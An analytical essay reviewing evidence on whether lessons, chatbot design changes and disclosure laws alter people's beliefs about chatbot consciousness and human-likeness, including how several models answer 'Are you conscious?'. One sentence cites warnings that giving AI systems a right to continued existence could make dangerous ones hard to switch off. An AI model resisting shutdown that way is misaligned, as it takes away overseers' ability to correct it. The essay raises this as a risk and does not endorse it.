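The critics of *Bad News* currently have the better case, because researchers outside the original group retested the game and found no gain. The short videos are better supported, since their tests included neutral posts from the start. Anyone adapting prebunking to chatbots would be wise to start from the videos and add practice with feedback.

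### Teaching people to credit chatbots with too little

General distrust has already appeared in a trial of an AI lesson. The Estonian students who read the longer text about ChatGPT rejected more of its correct advice, and their sensitivity fell from about 0.73 to 0.37, based on the published averages. With only 36 students, the true change could be much smaller. The French workshop, which gave pupils practice, seems to have made them more selective, so lessons don't inevitably cause general distrust.

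Those trials measured what students did with a chatbot's suggestions. A lesson about chatbot minds could produce the same pattern in beliefs if students learned to answer "no" to every question about what a chatbot has or can do. They would correctly say that it has no body, but they would also wrongly say that it can't work through a long task.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe public health campaigns that tried to reduce blame for mental illness by emphasising its biological causes. People learned that mental illness is not a choice, but they also became more likely to think it was hard-wired and untreatable, a belief that can influence employers and landlords. Telling people that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" could likewise unintentionally suggest that it cannot act.

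The fear that teaching could backfire is so far unconfirmed. Chen and colleagues' video portraying chatbots as machines barely changed ratings of chatbots' abilities, and the trials have not tested blunter lessons, like the school guidance denying that AI has any "intent". The problem would also be hard to detect with the usual questionnaires, because they have no right answers to compare the ratings with.

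Researchers could fix this by asking people about claims they have checked on a particular chatbot, half of them true and half false, and calculating d′ before and after the lesson. A true claim might be "It can search the web and use what it finds," and a false one "It remembers everything anyone has ever told it." The claims should all sound about equally plausible before the lesson, because obviously true headlines made the results of the first *Bad News* study hard to interpret.

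Beliefs about chatbot consciousness can't be scored as right or wrong, because nobody knows whether chatbots are conscious. But a lesson can still mislead people by presenting the question as settled. AI researchers surveyed about subjective experience thought machines were far more likely to have it in 2034 than in 2024. They may be badly wrong. But a 15-year-old who learns this year that machines can never feel anything will be in their early twenties by 2034, and may have to unlearn the lesson or may dismiss new evidence because of it.

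### Surer without being more accurate

Confidence is useful when it tracks accuracy. If people judge 60 percent of a set of claims correctly and think they got 60 percent right, they know when to check. Suppose a lesson raises their accuracy to 62 percent but their confidence to 80 percent. They now overestimate themselves by 18 points and see less reason to look anything up.

Teaching may have backfired in one early trial of the game *Bad News*. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported that the game increased players' resistance to false headlines (d = 0.60) and their confidence. In a later re-analysis of the same 198 people, players had not become significantly better at telling true from false (d = 0.09), but they had become more inclined to answer "false" (d = 0.47). The game therefore made players more confident in their judgements even though,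 on this measure, those judgements had hardly improved.

There is good evidence that AI lessons can make people more confident, but less evidence that they do so without improving people's judgment. All three of Chen and colleagues' videos made people surer of their ratings, but the trial could not measure the ratings' accuracy. The Estonian study comes closest to showing both effects, because students who read the longer text felt better informed about ChatGPT but used its advice no better.

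Teaching backfires if it makes students too certain that chatbots are conscious, or too certain that they aren't. For example, a lesson could move one student from "probably not" to "certainly not" and another from "perhaps" to "probably not". Both would score lower on a scale of mind attribution, but only the second would have moved closer to what most experts think.

### Spreading the idea it warns against

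A teacher who warns people about a false belief usually has to mention it, and repetition makes claims feel truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. According to van der Linden and colleagues, it occurs at all ages and even with claims that people know to be false, and the first few repetitions strengthen it most. In a pooled analysis described in a EurekAlert! press release, familiarity had the strongest effect of all. People who reported having already seen a headline were more likely to believe it. This is weaker evidence, since believing a headline may also make people more likely to remember it.

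Hardly anyone in the ten-country study brought up consciousness unprompted, so a national advert announcing that chatbots are not conscious would raise the question for many people who had never considered it. For many of them that would do no harm, because wondering about an open question is not a mistake. The campaign would backfire if they remembered the idea of chatbot consciousness but forgot the explanation. Van der Linden and colleagues name forgetting the correction as the main reason people return to beliefs they had given up.

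No AI trial has yet shown that a warning can spread the belief it warns against. The closest evidence is a weak result from Hou and colleagues, whose participants described a chatbot in slightly more human terms after reading about catastrophic risks from AI. A proper test would give one group a prebunking lesson about an advertising slogan, show another group neither the lesson nor the slogan, and question both groups a month later.

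Until someone runs that test, the advice from van der Linden and colleagues on health misinformation is a sensible guide. They recommend repeating a false claim only to correct it, and doing so briefly, with the correction more prominent. A lesson on chatbots could open with how a model learns to write about feelings, and quote "I missed you" only once pupils can explain where it came from.

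## Does changing the chatbot work better than teaching the user?

Changing how a chatbot writes or sounds has had more effect on how human it seems than short lessons have, though none of the trials compared the two directly. There is little sign that such changes affect whether people think the chatbot is conscious.

A change to the chatbot reaches everyone who uses it, including people who would skip an advert, and doesn't depend on users remembering what they were taught. A developer chooses the chatbot's name and picture, whether it has a voice, and whether it calls itself "I". The developer also influences how warmly it writes, whether it asks about the user's day, what it remembers, whether it claims to have feelings, and how it answers someone who asks if it is conscious.

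### A more human chatbot in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues followed their ten-country study with an experiment on 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Everyone talked to GPT-4o and knew it was an AI. The researchers varied its presentation and its sociability separately, which gave four versions.

The version with human presentation had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The alternative had a robot emoji and answered quickly and evenly. The sociable version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable one kept to facts and the task.

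People rated the chatbot that was human-like in both respects 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the one that was machine-like in both. Presentation alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone 0.18, so the two effects simply added up. The standard deviation follows from the published test statistic (5.59) and the group size (about 600):

standard error = 0.386 / 5.59 ≈ 0.069

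standard deviation = 0.069 × √(600 / 2) ≈ 1.2

d = 0.386 / 1.2 ≈ 0.32

For comparison, Chen and colleagues' machine video had no measurable effect on mind attribution, and the Würzburg module on why machines seem human lowered perceived agency by about 0.22 in a study without a control group. But those lessons were meant to change beliefs about minds, while "humanlike" partly describes a writing style. Someone who finds chatty, emoji-filled messages more humanlike than terse ones is not mistaken. Ratings of the chatbot's consciousness, intelligence and competence did not change significantly.

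Trust did not rise either. The researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. They tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002), and the data rule out a difference as large as d = 0.2. They wrote more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because it also wrote more to them.

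The results varied between countries. The most human version seemed significantly more humanlike to participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not to those in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians said they trusted the humanlike chatbot more. Japanese participants who used a version with the human presentation but not the sociability trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again. Only about 100 people per country used each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

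Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that human-like design is not risky in itself and that blanket restrictions would be a mistake. Their evidence supports this for casual conversation on everyday subjects, but it is little help in judging the risk to someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort every night.

### Which cues make the difference?

Reani and colleagues separated three cues in their financial advice chatbot. Users rated how human it seemed on a seven-point scale.

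| Cue | Machine-like version | Human-like version | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (a bot number or "David") | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Picture (a computer or a man's photo) | 3.75 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| Writing style (procedural or friendly) | 3.71 | 4.00 | 0.18 |

The name made no difference, and the effect of the photo was borderline. All three cues together produced d = 0.35, close to the result in the six-country experiment. A rule against human names would be easy to enforce but probably achieve very little.

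These cues had no direct effect on trust. The link between human-likeness and trust among these users may therefore arise partly because people who readily see human qualities in a machine also readily trust it.

Giving a chatbot a voice seems to affect people's perceptions more than having it say "I". *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated language model on 2,165 Americans. The model answered either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made the model seem more human and its information seem more accurate. Using "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky in only one context.

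Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, found similar results with 1,530 Americans. Adults aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less human than older people did and trusted it less, but there was no sign that the effect of the voice depended on age. Adding speech also raised perceived accuracy, although reading an answer aloud doesn't make it more likely to be right.

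Warmth has a larger effect. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, most of them young adults, each had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot. For about half of the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence between minimal, medium and maximal. Raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, but it raised trust by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 for warmth.

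A developer could therefore make a chatbot seem much less human without losing most of its users' trust. But a modest cut in warmth would achieve little, because 1.02 of the 1.31 points came between minimal and medium warmth, and going from medium to maximal made no reliable difference.

The other participants used a chatbot that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Both made the chatbot seem somewhat more human, by 0.37 and 0.49 points respectively. Cognitive empathy also raised trust by 0.50 points and usefulness by 0.87, while affective empathy had no significant effect on either. A chatbot could still tell a student, "You sound worried about the exam," without adding that it feels worried too. Leaving out that claim, which nobody can verify, would remove little that people find useful.

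*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to start with claims of feeling. It found that sentience changed people's reactions to an AI more than autonomy did, and that sentience raised perceived autonomy more than autonomy raised perceived sentience. A chatbot that seems to feel may therefore also seem more independent than it is.

There is much less evidence about memory. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) used language models to play both the users and the assistant. Giving the assistant a memory made two of the models playing users attribute more of a mind to it, while changing its style did not. Human users may react differently, but a chatbot that asks how yesterday's interview went obviously seems to care.

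Adding an explanation to the screen does not seem to help. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post, with or without a panel explaining its analysis. The panel did not reliably change trust or how human the assistant seemed. However, it explained one particular output, not how language models work.

### Counting human-like behaviour

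Developers can change these habits more deliberately if they can measure them. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, a test that counts how often 14 human-like behaviours appear in a chatbot's replies. The behaviours include claims to have a body or a personal history, expressions of feeling, and relationship-building, such as empathy and validation.

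One language model plays the user and holds 960 conversations of five exchanges each. Some openings invite a human-like answer, for example by asking what the chatbot enjoyed as a child. Three other models check the replies for each behaviour except the use of "I", which a program counts. A behaviour is scored as present if at least two of the three models find it. In a sample conversation about nerves at parties, a chatbot replied, "I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths."

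The researchers tested four models from 2024, made by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and found similar behaviour in all of them. Validating the user and using first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of each model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where users may be most likely to become attached.

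For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Once one behaviour had occurred, others became more likely in the next reply. A company that checks only single answers could miss much of what users see.

To find out whether the count matters to people, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One had instructions to show many of these behaviours and the other to show few. The average human-likeness ratings were 4.0 and 3.25 on a five-point scale. According to the published statistics, a random user of the first version would give a higher rating than a random user of the second about 70.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. If ratings follow a bell curve,

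d = √2 × z(70.5%) ≈ 1.41 × 0.54 ≈ 0.76.

This effect is more than twice the one in the six-country experiment, but it overstates what a developer could gain by toning down an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers compared two extremes and the unmodified model fell between them. Even the version with few human-like behaviours scored above the midpoint of the scale. Much of the impression probably comes from fluent, relevant conversation, which a developer can't remove without making the product useless.

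Newer tests measure specific risks. *CoMPASS* (2026) scores eight consumer models on seven signs that a chatbot is encouraging a one-sided attachment. Replies score from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment. Ordinary sympathy for a distressed user scores only 1, so a developer can get a good score without making the chatbot cold.

### What chatbots answer about their own consciousness

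In March and April 2026, Comșa opened new chats with eight models and asked each, "Are you conscious?" Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered no. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 said they did not know. Comșa published one answer from each model, and developers have since released newer models.

All three Anthropic models expressed uncertainty about whether they were conscious, while every model from the other four developers denied it. This split by company is much easier to explain if each company trains its models towards its preferred answer than if the answers came from introspection. Comșa also considers such training the likely source.

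Several denials covered more than consciousness. GPT-5.2 also denied having "intentions", and DeepSeek-V3.2 denied having "a will or desires". Like some school guidance, these answers could lead users to think these systems cannot pursue goals.

The uncertain answers had a different weakness. Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it might have some dim form of experience and that it was "equally possible" that it had none, which a reader could take to mean even odds. None of the Claude answers mentioned that most experts doubt current systems are conscious.

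Some of the denials were also good short lessons on why people see minds in chatbots, given when the user was curious about it. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 listed reasons why they might seem conscious, including an adaptable tone and the use of "I". But six of the eight answers ended by asking the user a question, one of the behaviors Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used to make a chatbot more sociable.

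### Denial or uncertainty?

The case for a scripted denial is mostly practical. A child can understand "no", and that answer is broadly consistent with most expert opinion. Someone who stays up late for fear of hurting a chatbot may need a clear reply more than an explanation of the philosophical debate.

Comșa objects that a flat denial of consciousness claims more certainty than anyone has. The denial also makes the chatbot inconsistent, because it says "I" while denying that it has a self. Comșa cites a 2026 study by Partishtha Sharma and Kaveri Bajaj in which telling users that a chatbot was not conscious made it seem more human. One result is not enough to show that denials backfire, but it is a good reason to test them before making them standard.

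Denials may also be easy to undo. Futurism's *I'm Sorry, Dave* describes research in which simple prompts that kept models focused on themselves led several model families to report subjective experience. A user who gets such a report after several denials might conclude that the denials were scripted and the report is true.

Training a chatbot not to claim consciousness can also change its answers on other subjects. Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* reports that a model became more likely to express belief in vampires, karma and ghosts after researchers removed its safeguards against claiming consciousness. Companies may therefore be unable to change a chatbot's answers about consciousness without changing others.

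It is more accurate for a chatbot to express uncertainty, provided that it includes the experts' doubts. Comșa's suggested reply includes them, and one version avoids "I". However, Comșa warns that avoiding "I" only on this subject could seem odd. The experiments with "I" also suggest that avoiding it would have little effect on how human the chatbot seems.

Users may hear "nobody knows" as "quite possibly yes". Signs of self-reflection strengthen the impression of consciousness, and a thoughtful answer about whether the chatbot can trust its own introspection contains many such signs. Comșa acknowledges that how users would react to an agnostic answer is not yet known. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive a denial, a statement of uncertainty or neither, and question them again a week later. Until someone runs such a study, the best reason to prefer a statement of uncertainty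 is that it is accurate.

### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, an executive at Microsoft AI, wants developers to stop building systems that seem conscious. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, he warned that AI is programmed to "hijack human empathy". People respond to the appearance of feeling, and companies decide how much of it to create. A widespread belief in conscious machines would have consequences even if it were false, so the argument does not depend on whether machines could ever be conscious.

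One of those consequences could be legal rights for AI, which 26.8 percent of American adults supported in 2023, according to the survey by Anthis and colleagues. Comșa also cites warnings that giving AI systems a right to continued existence indiscriminately could make dangerous ones hard to switch off.

This approach has a clear advantage over scripted denial because a chatbot that never says it missed someone has less to deny later. It can also still honestly say it is uncertain when a user asks directly whether it has feelings.

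But it may not work as well as Suleyman hopes. Most participants in the ten-country study rated GPT-4o conscious even though it was instructed not to claim emotions, and a plainer design did not significantly lower such ratings in the six-country experiment. There is also the moral objection that if a future system were conscious, a rule that it must never seem so would hide its consciousness.

### What a plainer chatbot would cost

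A company that makes its chatbot less human does the opposite of what most participants in the ten-country study wanted. People in the six-country experiment also wrote more to the most human version, and many companies want that kind of engagement.

Some users would lose more than entertainment if chatbots were less warm. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, participants rated chatbots with maximal warmth about half a point more useful than those with minimal warmth on a seven-point scale. Competence had a much larger effect, at three points, but warmth may matter more to people who find it hard to ask for help than to others. The grief of Replika users after updates also suggests that companies should be careful about suddenly changing a companion that people rely on.

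These experiments can't show how many users would leave for a warmer rival, because the researchers assigned each person a chatbot. But switching would be easy, and so would building the rival. Schimmelpfennig, Ibrahim and Kadambi, each with colleagues, changed an existing model's behaviour largely through written instructions. If a developer uses this method to make a chatbot plainer, another company that builds on the same model can use it to restore the warmth.

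Companies may also have other reasons to make AI seem conscious. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* argues that treating AI systems as persons would make it harder to hold their makers responsible when something goes wrong. Commercial interests affect the research too. Google sells a chatbot, and its staff helped write several of these studies, including the one that found no general rise in trust. Independent teams should try to replicate that result before regulators rely on it.

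A company acting alone has the most reason to stop its chatbot from claiming to share users' feelings, because those claims add little to the chatbot's usefulness. It has the least reason to make the chatbot less warm, because users like warmth and competitors can easily offer it.

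## Do disclosure laws and mandatory reminders work?

A notice that the user is talking to an AI can correct the mistaken belief that a human is typing. But there is little evidence that such notices change what people believe about a chatbot's feelings, and researchers do not appear to have tested the repeated reminders that several laws now require.

A law can bind all competing companies, which no company can do alone. Most laws on this subject require a plain notice that the chatbot is an AI, or is not a human, which anyone can check. Some American legislators want to go further and declare in law that AI has no consciousness. Other rules restrict the chatbot's design, for example by banning virtual partners for children.

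### What four laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It covers any AI system meant to interact directly with people, including customer-service bots as well as companion apps. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The amendments that weakened the duty to train staff in AI literacy did not change this duty. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, they postponed only one part of Article 50, the duty to mark AI-generated content, and gave systems already in use before August until 2 December to comply. Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up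 to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service and similar purposes. Companies must tell adults that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". Since 1 January 2026, anyone injured by a violation has been able to sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever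 is greater.

New York requires more notices. Its law took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to AI companions, which Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes as systems that simulate a human relationship in sustained, personalised conversations. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that this requirement covers users of all ages. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Users cannot sue, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

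China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, study aids and work assistants without such interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat the message in a pop-up window or something equally prominent.

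China's rules also require a reminder about time for all users after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), puts it in a separate sentence that applies to everyone. Serious violations can bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to twice that if they harm users' lives or health. These fines are far below the European maximum, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is probably a stronger threat.

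Suppose someone talks to a companion app for five hours without a break. Leaving aside China's extra pop-up for signs of dependence, the four laws would require these messages:

| | Adult who knows it is an AI | 15-year-old whose age the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One at the start, unless the fact is obvious | One at the start, unless the fact is obvious |
| California | None | One notice, and a reminder after three hours |
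| New York | One at the start and one after three hours | One at the start and one after three hours |
| China | One notice, and time reminders after two and four hours | The same, with extra safety settings for minors |

Few conversations last long enough to trigger New York's three-hour reminder. Someone who chats for 40 minutes every evening would see about 365 opening notices a year but never the reminder. The reminders reach only people who use a companion for hours at a stretch, and a user can be deeply attached without having such long sessions.

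More American states will soon have similar rules. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws in twelve states, all of which require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. The laws in Hawaii, New York and California are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law also requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, a rule that several other states apply only to minors. Without this rule, a user could read an accurate notice and then a chatbot message that contradicts it.

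### Declaring that AI has no consciousness

None of the four laws requires a company to tell users that its chatbot feels nothing. PlainStamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, a web page of sample notices for companies, suggests the words "it is unable to feel human emotion" and links them to a New York bill. But the section that New York enacted requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. A company that copied the sample would be making a claim about the chatbot's mind that the law doesn't require. The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that the chatbot has no emotions or only that it has no human ones.

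Bills in Ohio and Missouri would make it law that AI systems are not sentient. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare them "nonsentient entities for all legal purposes", according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which analyses bills for the state's legislators. No AI system could become a legal person, and the law could not consider one to be conscious or self-aware. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature, and the legal tracker ungovr still listed it there around June. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends this month.

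Legislators in the Missouri House of Representatives introduced two matching bills for the 2026 session, *HB 1769* and *HB 1746*, both named the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". According to their summaries, the bills would also prevent an AI system from being anyone's spouse. The sponsor of *HB 1769* had already introduced the same proposal in 2025 as *HB 1462*.

A legislature can deny AI legal personhood, and decide whether a chatbot may marry, own property or take the blame for an accident, without mentioning consciousness. It has no power to decide whether a chatbot feels anything. Declarations that AI is non-sentient would bind courts and officials but wouldn't show users any message, so they would affect public beliefs mostly through news reports. People who read that a state had made such a declaration might well conclude that scientists had settled the question. The declaration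 would also stay in force until somebody repealed it, even if the evidence changed.

### Rules on the design itself

China's law restricts design more than the other three do. Providers may not aim to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a parent's consent to offer other emotional chatbots to children under 14. They must also tell users before closing a service, which might soften the kind of grief Replika users reported after sudden changes.

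Some of these rules will be hard to apply. One forbids "excessively catering to users" in a way that induces emotional dependence, according to the translation in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A regulator would have to decide how much agreement is excessive, and then show that the agreement caused the dependence. Chen Liang, a law school dean who supports the rules, expects them to turn companies away from maximising immersion and engagement, but the newspaper quoted this forecast only two weeks after the rules took effect.

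California considered similar restrictions but left them out of the law it enacted. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required companies to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. That version also required a notice every three hours for all users, not just minors.

Ten of the twelve state laws give minors extra protection. Tobey and colleagues list measures such as preventing chatbots from offering points or rewards for continued use, or from discouraging children from seeking help from adults. Connecticut goes further and bans a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. These rules target what chatbots do to children, so they can work even if children's beliefs about chatbots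 never change.

### What people do when they learn it is a machine

Disclosure can have a large effect on people who did not already know they were talking to a chatbot. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not reveal what it was, it sold as much as experienced workers. When it said it was a chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80 percent. Customers who knew were curter and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same.

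This is the best case for a notice at the start, and it suggests that disclosure can reduce some kinds of mind attribution. But those customers had answered a phone call and had good reason to expect a person. People who download a companion app have chosen an AI, so they learn nothing new from the notice.

A newer experiment shows that disclosure can also raise trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, to three groups. All of them saw six replies by a bot to social media posts and six images attached to news stories, all generated by AI. One group saw no labels. Another saw the label "AI social bots" beside the bot's name. The third saw the same label and could hover over it to read that a large language model produced the replies automatically. The images had their own simple or detailed labels.

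The simple label made students pay more attention to the bots and trust them more, although it lowered their trust in news stories. The detailed label slightly lowered trust in the bots. One possible reason is that people who already think well of AI may take a label as a recommendation. In a 2025 survey the researchers cite, 87 percent of the Chinese public trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, so an American trial might find the opposite.

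The study is small. If each group had 20 students, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is about

1.96 × √(2 / 20) ≈ 0.62

standard deviations in either direction, which is larger than most of the effects of lessons on beliefs. The students also read a bot's replies to other people instead of talking to it themselves, and the researchers measured trust, not beliefs about minds. Their review of earlier work found conflicting results too, with disclosure raising trust in some studies and making no clear difference in others.

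The most relevant evidence on attachment is the four-week British experiment, in which people grew sadder when conversations with a warm language model ended, even though they knew it was an AI. That knowledge was not enough to prevent attachment. No participants were randomly assigned to receive reminders, so a reminder might still have weakened the attachment somewhat.

Telling users what a chatbot lacks, such as consciousness, might work differently from telling them it is an AI. If other researchers confirm the finding that such denials make a chatbot seem more human, a law requiring a denial of consciousness could strengthen the misperception it was meant to prevent.

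### Seeing the same notice every day

People pay less attention to a message the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. There are no trials of this with chatbots, so the closest evidence comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over five working days. Attention fell as the warnings repeated and only partly recovered between days. In a second experiment, people installing apps on their phones saw warnings about what each app could access. Over three weeks, they became much less likely to heed the warnings.

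Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in both experiments. Companies could also vary how chatbot notices look, since the California and New York laws prescribe only what a notice must convey. But neither law requires variation, and a company that wants to keep people talking to its chatbot has little reason to make its notice more striking.

Security warnings are an imperfect comparison because each one required a decision about a particular app, whereas a chatbot notice repeats one fact and requires no response. Users may learn to ignore it even faster. But repetition makes claims feel truer, so a notice could strengthen the belief that a chatbot isn't human, even in someone who barely looks at it. That would help the few users who are unsure whether a human is typing, but most people who open a companion app already know that no human is.

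The break reminder in California's law suggests something the user can do, so it could work without changing what the user believes, even with a teenager who already knows the chatbot is a program. A trial could compare the reminder with the statement alone that the chatbot is not human. California's law combines the two in one message, so data from its use alone would not show which part made the difference.

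### Could reminders hurt lonely users?

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that mandatory reminders could be useless or even harmful. Many users seek out a chatbot knowing that it is not human, but the laws are based on the assumption that people are harmed because they forget or do not realise this. Laestadius considers it a mistake to expect reminders to greatly reduce the risks for these users, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

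Their second objection concerns isolated people, who may turn to a chatbot because they feel they have nobody else. As The Independent explains the argument, such a user could be upset first by whatever led them to the chatbot and then by the reminder that the thing they are confiding in is fundamentally different from them. The researchers want studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them, but they do not want to abolish them. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also call for research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

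The first objection has good support. Many attached users say they know their chatbot isn't real, so a notice that it isn't human cannot correct anything. The second objection is plausible but untested. The paper is an opinion piece, and nobody has shown how often a reminder causes distress, how long the distress lasts, or whether it leads some people to seek human company instead.

A timer makes the problem more likely. The three-hour rules in New York and California apply regardless of what the user has just written, so a reminder could appear while someone is describing a bereavement. China's extra pop-up goes to users who show signs of dependence, who may be the people a reminder would hurt most. Careful wording could reduce this risk. For example, "This is an AI, and here is how to reach a person" is honest and also offers some help.

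Supporters of California's law made their case before this paper appeared. They included the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the children's media group Common Sense Media, while an industry coalition led by the trade association TechNet opposed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Supporters cited children whose relationships with chatbots ended in serious harm, including a Florida teenager who died by suicide, and the lack of safeguards on the services those children used. Besides notices, the law required companies to have a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide.

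The argument for reminders is stronger for minors than for adults. Rhode Island's school guidance notes that some pupils think a real person may be inside the AI, and young children are less likely than adults to fully understand what a companion app is when they choose one. A reminder also costs almost nothing and reaches children whose schools never teach the subject. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that a lonely 16-year-old may know the facts as well as any adult and be just as easily hurt by a reminder.

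California's final text partly accommodates both sides. It spares adults who would not be misled and keeps the timed reminders for minors. Researchers could find out within months whether those reminders protect teenagers or upset them. They could run a trial that randomly varies the wording and timing among users who agree to take part, then ask those users about their mood, beliefs and contact with other people.

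### Enforcement and evaluation so far

No regulator appears to have penalised a company yet for failing to give one of these notices. The European and Chinese duties are only a few months old, and New York's has applied for little more than a year.

Authorities have used other laws against chatbot companies. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, in separate suits that share long identical passages. None of the eight states had a companion-chatbot law in force. In the same week, 40 attorneys general sought protections for users in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that an earlier investigation by several states had found potential violations of consumer protection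 and privacy law. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) reports that Italian authorities fined Replika's maker €5 million under data protection law.

Official data will not soon show whether the notices work. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts, but not how many reminders they sent or what users did next. The nine state laws that take effect in 2027 could provide better evidence if researchers survey companion chatbot users in those states before and after the laws begin, and ask the same questions of users in states without such a law.

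## What could a national campaign achieve, compared with design rules and law?

A national campaign would probably reduce the share of people who hold a mistaken belief about chatbots by about one percentage point or less, and much of that change would fade within months. Design rules could do more while in force, but the evidence for them mostly concerns how human a chatbot seems and offers little sign that they affect whether people think it is conscious. Legal notices could reach every user, but their effect on beliefs about chatbot minds is still unknown.

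The estimate of what a campaign could achieve is based on research on false news and public health, so it is reliable only to the extent that those subjects are comparable to chatbots.

### How well does the misinformation evidence transfer?

Readers can check a false headline by asking who published it and whether other outlets report the same thing, but these checks don't help with the impression that a chatbot has a mind. That impression forms in the user's own conversations, which no other outlet covers, and the user already knows which company made the chatbot.

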